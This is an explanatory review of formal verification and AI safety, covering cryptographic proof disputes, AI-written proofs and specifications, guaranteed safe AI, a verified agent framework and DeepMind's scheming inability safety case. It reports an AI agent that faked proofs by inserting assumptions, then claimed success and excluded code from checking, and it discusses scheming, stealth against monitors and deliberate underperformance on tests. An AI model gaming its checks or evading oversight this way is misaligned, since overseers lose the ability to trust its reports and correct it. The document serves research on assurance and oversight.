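Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied on February 12, a week after the first post. He said that Cryspen's guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust Hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. As an example of what verification achieves, he gave HACL*, a library with 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users reported were in the unverified C, so reviewers can concentrate on about 1 per cent of the library.

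Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in libcrux. One was in the ARM fallback, which he had written and had not been able to run on his test machines. The other was in unverified code around HACL*. He also said that a compiler can undo the protection against timing attacks, so Cryspen gives no formal guarantee of that protection in the compiled program. The "secret independence" in the 2025 description is therefore a property of the source code and may not hold for the compiled program, whose timing an attacker measures.

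He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software answered by citing the two wrong specifications and the false lemma, and complained that the reply had not mentioned hpke-rs. It also said that Cryspen had blocked its account on GitHub, where it was submitting fixes, and later merged those fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive.

Whether Bhargavan's sentence was right depends on what counts as verified code. None of the four faults in specifications and proofs is known to have caused an error in the running software. But the status document listed several modules as having complete proofs when the build was not checking those proofs, and someone writing a safety case would have relied on that document.

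Cryspen conceded some points and announced clearer documentation of what its proofs cover. An advisory on February 13 listed the counter overflow among the bugs fixed in hpke-rs, and Wiz's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits Kobeissi with reporting the overflow first. On March 4 Cryspen fixed both faults in the signature check and again credited Kobeissi.

Symbolic Software conceded that the running code was correct in both specification cases and that the multiplication error could not affect deployed signatures. Its paper criticising Hax, *The Verification Facade* (2026), also reports experiments confirming that the tool provides "genuine verification" for simple code, such as arithmetic with fixed limits and loops of known length.

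The same post shows how a proof can succeed without constraining the part of the code that matters. The cipher ChaCha20 scrambles data by rotating bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library specifies the type of result a rotation returns, but not what the rotation does. F* would therefore also accept rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would weaken the cipher. Kobeissi wrote this example as a demonstration and did not find it in libcrux. Standard test vectors, which pair inputs with their correct outputs, would catch the altered rotations immediately.

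Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented the scope of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Security software written and proved by AI agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a study in which AI agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The software included cryptographic algorithms, secure connections and a messaging client, and the proofs were checked. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for their modules.

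The agents wrote code and annotations, ran the proof tool GNATprove, and used its error messages to make repairs. GNATprove generates proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for the code to meet its annotations. All 49,280 passed. For a few algorithms, including AES and the SHA hash functions, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For the post-quantum algorithms and the communication protocols, they mostly show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

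FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum algorithms, packs a message into a grid of numbers. The smallest version packs two bits into each number, and the larger versions pack more. The agent's code always packed two, so the smallest version passed its tests but the larger ones were wrong. For example, if a message begins 110100 and the version requires three bits per number, the correct groups are 110 and 100, but the code would produce 11, 01 and 00. The proofs still held because the error causes no overflow or out-of-range array access. Known-answer tests compare the output with published correct results, and only those for the larger versions exposed the fault.

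The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, so they contained no specification of correct encoding. Philipp presents this, less precisely, as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

A similar fault appeared in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a set order, and the agent swapped the second and third. All the proofs passed, and the opening handshake succeeded because it does not use these keys. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the program against itself would have missed the fault, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

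Agents also interfered with the checking. While working on ML-KEM, an agent that could not complete some proofs inserted statements that made GNATprove assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. The agent later excluded sections of code from the proof altogether, which SPARK permits for legitimate reasons such as network access. As with libcrux's skipped proofs, a reviewer has to find out what the tool checked before interpreting the result.

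Philipp supervised the FrodoKEM work for about six hours, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior developer doing a similar job by hand. He estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but says this single comparison is only illustrative.

### Proofs that reach the machine code

Philipp's proofs concern source code, so a compiler bug could still make the finished program wrong. Later work in 2026 removes the need to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports AI-written proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library that AI models wrote in assembly language, has proofs that each algorithm is correct and that its running time does not reveal secrets.

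In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) verified Signal's own library. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean, establishing properties such as forward secrecy (stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages). These are the first proofs to connect a widely used protocol's security guarantees to its unmodified code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people still have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

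That boundary is much narrower than libcrux's and would exclude many of the faults in unverified wrappers and fallbacks. Errors in the trusted lines would still matter, for example if someone described a processor instruction incorrectly, as in Cryspen's definition of multiplication, or wrote a security property that was too weak.

### How often AI models write faulty specifications

If AI models are to write specifications as well as proofs, somebody has to measure how good the specifications are. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each problem, a model had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 to write two formal statements for Verus, a verifier for Rust. One statement defined which inputs are valid, and the other defined which outputs are correct for a given input.

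In one of their examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain a 20 also accepts position 3. Verus could then certify a program that returns any matching position.

To detect such mistakes, the researchers extended Verus so that it could run specifications on concrete cases. They took correct cases from the official Codeforces tests and many of the incorrect ones from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. If a hack made a program give a wrong answer, a good specification should reject that answer. The researchers showed the models three correct examples for each problem and no incorrect ones.

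| Model | Specifications that accept every correct case | Specifications that also reject every incorrect case |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the gpt5.3-codex specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted something they should have rejected. The share was about 6 per cent for gemini-3.1pro. The three open-source models passed all the tests on only 21.5 to 25.5 per cent of problems, often because their specifications did not compile.

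These shares do not directly measure how often a wrong program would pass. The incorrect cases include invalid inputs as well as wrong outputs, and a specification that accepts invalid inputs only requires a program to handle more inputs than necessary. A specification that excludes valid inputs fails the correct cases, but it can also let a wrong program through, because Verus does not check what the program does with the excluded inputs.

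Problem difficulty alone does not explain the failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single correct answer for each input and for which gpt5.3-codex had written a faulty specification. The same model solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary Python program. It was less reliable at reviewing its own specifications, judging 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests to be correct.

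## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

A specification for a cipher or a search routine defines which outputs are correct. Harm to people comes later, when a machine or a person acts on an output. Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that tries to extend proofs to those effects by adding a mathematical model of the world the AI system operates in.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group of seventeen includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on *Reluplex*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss a failure that a user or attacker later finds. ChatGPT went through months of detailed testing, but users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release.

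### The three parts

A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system, or a single output from it, against the specification and issues a certificate that other people can inspect.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, researchers can verify only how outputs depend on inputs. The ten ACAS Xu properties described only that relationship. To look for near collisions, Bak and Tran had to add a small world model of how the two aircraft fly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also has a world model, made up of response times and braking rates.

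Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. They rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
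|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures, using the system's internal states | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

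In the guaranteed safe AI framework, strong guarantees require a verifier at one of the top three levels. A verifier at the lowest of these three can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

### What a certificate establishes

The simplest certificate is a proof that the AI system always meets the specification in the world model. A weaker one gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest gives an estimate of that limit, which becomes more accurate as the verifier computes more. All three are relative to the model, so none applies to the real world until somebody shows that the model is close enough to reality.

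Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then the probability that the system meets the specification in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this comes to 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The system may do better, because it can stay safe even when the model is wrong. To guarantee 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most about 0.00001.

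The proof does not supply ε. An engineer could test the model's predictions against what happens, but would need about 300,000 steps without an error to be 95 per cent confident that ε is that low, and the result would hold only if later conditions resembled those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary testing, so a guaranteed safe system still depends partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

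They propose two ways to limit the damage. Operators can run the system for a short period and verify it again before continuing, which keeps n small. They can also monitor whether the world behaves as the model predicts, and switch to a simpler backup system if it does not. Switching the system off may not be enough. For example, a self-driving car cannot safely lose its controller on the road. A monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch early enough for the backup to reach a safe state.

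Even if the world model were perfect, the specification could still be wrong. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, so engineers use proxies that are easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. The system could then hurt people even though the certificate is true of the proxy.

### A proof about a DNA synthesiser

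In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to plan a biological attack, and argue that provable checks could stop it at every stage. Under one of their proposals, DNA synthesis machines, which produce genetic material to order, "would not operate without a proof of safety".

The proof could be about several different things. The two papers between them suggest at least four, which differ greatly in difficulty:

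| What somebody would prove | What the proof would need |
|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences that are safe for people | A model of what any sequence can do to a human body |
| For each accepted sequence, the risk of harmful use is below a set limit | A model of how molecular structure relates to disease |
| The machine cannot make certain known pathogens | A list of pathogens and a rule for comparing orders with it |
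| The machine accepts only orders with a valid digital signature | Verified software and secure hardware |

The hazard is harm to people, and the property at the top of the table comes closest to excluding it. Biology is nowhere near supporting a proof of that property. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that biologists do not know what much of the genetic material found in people does, and that predicting the effects of a new sequence would also involve quantum chemistry.

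The signature check at the bottom is much easier. Tegmark and Omohundro describe "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it, and a valid signature is one of the rules they mention. A proof could establish that the machine never starts without one. This property concerns which orders the machine accepts. To get from there to the safety of people, a safety case would need further assumptions:

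- The people who sign orders correctly judge which sequences could cause harm.
- The machine makes the sequence in the order and nothing else.
- The machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, including its hardware.
- Customers use the material in the way the approval assumed.
- Every machine that could make a dangerous sequence has the same check.

Safety depends mostly on correctly judging which sequences are harmful. If the reviewers wrongly approve one dangerous sequence in a thousand, a flawless proof about signatures does not reduce that error rate.

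The proof would still be useful, because a review committee can do little if the machine runs without its approval. "Provably safe DNA synthesis" could describe either the property about signatures or the one about safety for people, and the relevance gap would appear if somebody proved the first and presented it as the second.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. They reason that computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile and sufficiently capable AI may find it. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the goal is to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

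The reasoning works for properties of the computer, such as whether every state it can reach requires a signature, because in principle one could check every state. But "nobody falls ill" is not such a property, so proving it would also require a formal description of the biology, and the proof would then be about that description. Tegmark and Omohundro list limiting the errors in such descriptions among the unsolved challenges.

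### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds wants AI safety research to include formal verification, but he thinks many papers overstate what it can achieve. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether programs have stated properties.

One of his objections is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which is far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he says their conclusions would then be irrelevant to the model that actually runs.

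This objection does not apply to a verifier that checks outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI system to remain a black box, provided the verifier can establish that the system's outputs are safe. For example, a verifier could check a proposed power grid schedule without knowing how a neural network arrived at it.

The objection is stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to use neural networks to discover algorithms and then deploy those algorithms as ordinary verified code. They expect no loss of performance because they think neural networks get their power from how they learn, not how they run. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that waiting until then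 would be too late. They hope a separate AI could extract the code from the network instead.

His main objection is to the world model. He says the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. That is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data, but an explicit assumption can still go unchecked. The condition on packet numbers was explicit in the proof of WPA2's cipher, yet for years nobody noticed that the handshake could break it.

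They also reply that the model can give a range of possibilities instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier can require safety across the whole range. A driving model can assume that the car in front brakes at anything up to 8 m/s². This bound is more likely to be true than a single predicted value, but it is wrong if the car brakes harder, and a wider range makes the system less useful. A DNA synthesiser that rejected everything not yet proved harmless would protect people well but also reject many sequences that researchers need for medicines.

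People are especially hard to model in this way, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what each person might do and proving safety for everything on the list. For a chatbot that gives advice, a realistic list would include misunderstanding the advice and misusing it. Hardly any useful answer will pass if the list includes every possible reaction, but the proof does not cover any reaction left out.

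Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such an AI would need a good model of the world, so people should be able to build one too. This does not follow, because an AI with a harmful plan needs to predict the consequences of that plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Even if the argument were right, a good enough model might become available only when the dangerous AI did.

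The objection about the world model therefore still applies to biology, conversation and most other settings where people's reactions matter, but it is much weaker for software and simple machines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting there, with computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted location. They say such partial successes would be worthwhile even if their more ambitious proposals failed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a precedent, a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

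Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that informal arguments and tests do not produce a number that society can regulate. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the collapse rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

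The comparison with bridges supports their case only where an equivalent theory exists. Engineers can calculate the load on a beam, but nobody can calculate the effect of a chatbot's advice. A world model also has to include every effect that matters to safety, and somebody has to identify those effects before a verifier can prove anything. The objection is therefore valid insofar as threat modelling has to come first. In fields without good theory, threat modelling may be most of what researchers can do. But the objection does not show that a proof is wasted effort once the threats are clear and the system is simple enough to model.

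The last difficulty is knowing whether a proof applies to a particular machine. Dalrymple and colleagues say that parties who distrust each other could all check the same certificate. They could check the mathematics this way, but a regulator also has to know that the machine on site has the chips and software the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, still considers the problem open and says that adapting existing methods will take further work.

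### A verified agent framework

Some of the narrow systems now exist. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a safety property of PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An agent framework is the ordinary software that carries out the actions a language model proposes, such as reading a file. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and believe theirs is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework.

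The proof does not depend on the model's weights, because it assumes nothing about the model. The model can choose any action that the framework's interface can express, at every step and in any order. Whatever the model chooses, the framework has to enforce three rules: it reads files only inside a designated folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps.

Their theorem has two premises:

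1. An abstract model of the framework follows the rules for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of a more detailed model matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect, and whenever the abstract step follows the rules, so does the detailed one.

The two models start in matching states, and each step leads to another matching pair. By induction, the detailed model follows the rules at every step. Dafny checks both premises for PocketFlow. The proof covers every choice of action, so it stays valid if somebody replaces the language model with a more capable or less trustworthy one.

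To apply the theorem to the running system, Moon and Varshney also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the modelled interface. They call this assumption effect exclusivity, and it is part of W in the W, S, R scheme. Dafny does not prove it, and the engineers who deploy the framework have to make it true. They also have to trust Dafny, the written rules, and the small piece of code that passes the model's chosen actions to the framework.

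The theorem's relevance depends on the hazard. If the hazard is an agent reading private files outside its folder, the proved rule is almost the same as the requirement, and effect exclusivity is the main gap between them. If the hazard is an agent deceiving its user, the theorem gives no protection, because an agent can follow all three rules and still write something false. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the guarantee because judging them requires interpreting the text. They also exclude faults in the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware, as well as effects of timing and of several processes running at once. They recommend combining the framework with sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and with separate methods for checking what the model writes.

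The strength of the guarantee also depends on how many kinds of action the interface offers. PocketFlow's interface offers four. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for commercial frameworks with dozens, and they note that including a general-purpose command line would make the guarantee far weaker.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. Moon and Varshney had Opus write the safety property without seeing the implementation, so that it wouldn't just restate what the code did. They then ran automatic checks, including tests of whether a proof would still pass with most of its content removed or an error planted in it. Dafny verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

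A comparison run shows how a proof like this can become irrelevant without anyone noticing. The researchers applied the same template of safety rules to an agent that retrieves documents, although the template had no place for that agent's main actions. This time they let the AI see the implementation while it wrote the property. The AI left the relevant part of the record empty, so the corresponding safety rule was vacuously true, because there were no entries to check. The proof passed all the automatic checks and Dafny accepted it, but nothing was monitoring the agent's actions. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

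### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who co-led the 2024 paper with Joar Skalse, set up the programme and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

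ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need, but Dalrymple stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, he says that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and that he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing and checking formal models.

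ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which events had since ruled out. Existing projects on physical systems could run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

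In a revised plan in May 2026, Ammann acknowledged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. A funding call that closed on July 1 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

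ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models. Even so, the new focus is on systems that are relatively easy to model. For example, a firewall's specification can refer to packets and permissions, and does not need a theory of how people behave.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its published results so far are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and begun developing tools with companies. The general toolkit is fully funded, and ARIA plans to release it as open source. Neither the revised plan nor the web page reports a system in everyday use with the kind of quantitative guarantee the programme set out to demonstrate.

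Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both, for example by revealing hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives a surprising result. According to the plan, verification of scientific models of things like epidemics or the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof that an epidemic model is consistent would not show that its forecasts are right.

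## Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case and its external review

Moon and Varshney's guarantee does not cover deception. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed one form of deception, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The safety case uses tests, not proofs, to assess abilities the model would need for scheming. A test result is weaker evidence than a proof, but its relevance also depends on how much less likely severe harm is if the model really does lack those abilities.

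### The argument from inability

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents the scheming inability safety case. It argues that the model would be unable to do severe harm even if its goals were bad, and does not try to show that those goals are harmless.

As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has two premises:

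1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowing facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as who is monitoring, and being able to use them. If H stands for severe harm, T for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is

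H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid, but the tests support only its second premise. If some route to severe harm doesn't require both abilities, the model could lack one or both and still cause that harm. The first premise therefore acts as the satisfaction argument, linking the test results to the hazard.

DeepMind supported the stealth part of that premise by comparing AI with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If DeepMind oversees an AI at least as closely, and the AI resembles people in the relevant ways, the AI would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues checked the cited works and found support for a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in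 degrees and matters for safety. One of those works also describes ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness.

For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests covered skills such as avoiding detection by a monitor and influencing people's decisions, and DeepMind compared the model's results with those of a few human participants. The situational awareness tests mostly checked whether the model, working as an agent on a computer, would discover and use facts about its own setup. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, so the case had lapsed before the external review appeared in April 2026.

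### The external review

Six people reviewed the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield developed with Rushby. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of developers who assess their own work. They applied the standards of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or regarded it as research. Some of their criticisms, such as the lack of hazard logs and numerical risk targets, carry less weight if the case was research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and found the case unusually explicit about its weaknesses.

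Two undefined terms affect the argument on either reading. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

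### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers object mainly to the first premise. They cite two cases in which a single change, accepted under ordinary oversight, caused great damage without stealth.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers estimate losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. Both incidents depended on access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls.

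CrowdStrike's loss counts as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's doesn't, because it is less than half their threshold. CrowdStrike's loss might not count under a definition in another DeepMind paper, which limits the term to incidents serious enough "to significantly harm humanity". But DeepMind left the exact threshold open, which makes the claim hard to refute or rely on.

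Both cases were also accidents that involved no scheming. They count directly against one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They also count against the headline claim, which was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and did not mention scheming. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

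However, DeepMind's paper mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the two accidents are weaker evidence against that narrower claim because they do not show how often deliberate attempts would succeed. They are still somewhat relevant, since someone who approves a faulty change made by mistake would probably approve the same change made on purpose. But an accident can come from any of the huge number of changes that companies make every year, while a schemer has to find a change that will do enough damage and get past the checks. A schemer may also have to hide its intentions from monitors over a long period, and a failed attempt could expose it.

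A deliberate case would be better evidence, but the reviewers mention one, Société Générale, only briefly. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion, well above $1 billion, after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, built up huge unauthorised positions under ordinary oversight and concealed them with fictitious trades. To refute the stealth premise with this case, the reviewers would have to show that his concealment fell short of the top human level, but they only assert it.

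### Harm without either ability

The reviewers also describe routes to harm that don't involve scheming. In one scenario, an engineer gives an AI coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. An ordinary change in traffic then brings down cloud services that airlines, hospitals and payment companies depend on. The agent needs only the ability to write and modify code, so the outage would still happen even if DeepMind's tests measured its stealth and situational awareness correctly.

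A scheming model may also need less ability than DeepMind assumed in its tests, because its surroundings can supply some of it. Instructions, stored memory and documents can give a model information about its situation that it would otherwise have to work out. Software that lets it take many steps can combine actions that look harmless individually into a harmful sequence. The reviewers divided the deployed system into eleven parts, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and thought DeepMind's tests had examined only the language model.

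### How strongly the tests support each claim

The reviewers graded each test result by how much more likely that result would be if a claim were true than if the claim were false. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters in deployment | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
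| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Failing DeepMind's stealth tests can be stronger evidence that a model lacks stealth on that kind of task than that it lacks stealth in deployment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts out 50 per cent confident in each claim. If a model without stealth on these tasks fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it fails 20 per cent of the time, a failure raises confidence in the first claim to 83 per cent. But a model that could act stealthily in deployment, with the help of memory and tools, might still fail 70 per cent of the time when tested without them. With the 95 per cent figure unchanged, a failure would then raise confidence in the second claim to only 58 per cent.

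The reviewers gave no such figures, because the probabilities are subjective and the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check much the same thing: whether the model realises it must modify a configuration file to finish its task. A model could fail all nine because it is bad at using tools. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it.

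These judgements come from a few people, and the two reviewers who did the grading found the exercise more useful than its results. But their main distinction, between how the model performs on these tasks and whether the tasks resemble deployment, is sound. Better scores or more test runs would settle only the first question.

### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

DeepMind had raised many of these doubts itself. The reviewers list the defeaters that it identified:

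- A model might be so good at coding or hacking that people cannot understand what it is doing, and then it would need little stealth.
- It might act faster than people can respond, or have more chances than an employee to cause harm.
- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of employees, because of the volume of code to check or because strict oversight costs money.
- The tests might be too hard or too specific to say much about real sabotage.
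- The model might have done badly on purpose, or might do better with improved tools.
- The comparison with people rested on few participants and noisy results.

The first three defeaters concern relevance, since each describes how a model without top human-level stealth could still do severe harm. The others mainly concern whether the tests measured the right abilities accurately. DeepMind acknowledged that the defeaters were important but thought the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Listing the defeaters made the reviewers' work easier, but DeepMind's conclusion still depended on setting them aside.

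### Rebuilding the case for a robotics company

In August 2026, a team again led by Barrett tried to reuse the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The team imagined a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots.

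DeepMind's case was little help because it covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and RobotCorp would be buying the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, one that relies on safeguards around the model. How much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it. In the W, S, R scheme, DeepMind's oversight was part of W, and a customer cannot assume that its own W is the same.

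DeepMind's threshold for severe harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which needs to prevent even a single death. The team defined unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The new main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm over three months. The team allotted half of this probability to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming. An accident like CrowdStrike's would fall under mistakes, so the argument about scheming no longer has to cover it. But the team left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it did not write, and it did not explain how it arrived at 1 in 10,000.

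For scheming that harms people through the robots' code, the case has three legs:

1. The agent lacks the ability to scheme.
2. Physical limits on the robot prevent injury even if its code is harmful.
3. Checks on the code catch harmful changes before they enter the product.

The team plans to drop the first leg, which it adopted from DeepMind. The second leg is much more directly connected to the hazard. For example, if hardware limits how hard a robot can push, the limit holds whether the fault in the code came from scheming or from a mistake. But such a limit would not prevent every harm in the team's definition, because faulty code could cost RobotCorp more than $10 million without hurting anyone.

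In the third leg, the team withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees, because no measurement could confirm or refute it. The team replaced it with a testable claim that the checks catch at least a set share of the harmful changes people deliberately plant in the code. The team assumes an opponent who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many changes. Replacing the assumption removed four of the ten defeaters against the oversight argument, including the worry that an AI might outwit human reviewers, since the new claim does not rely on people being cleverer than the AI.

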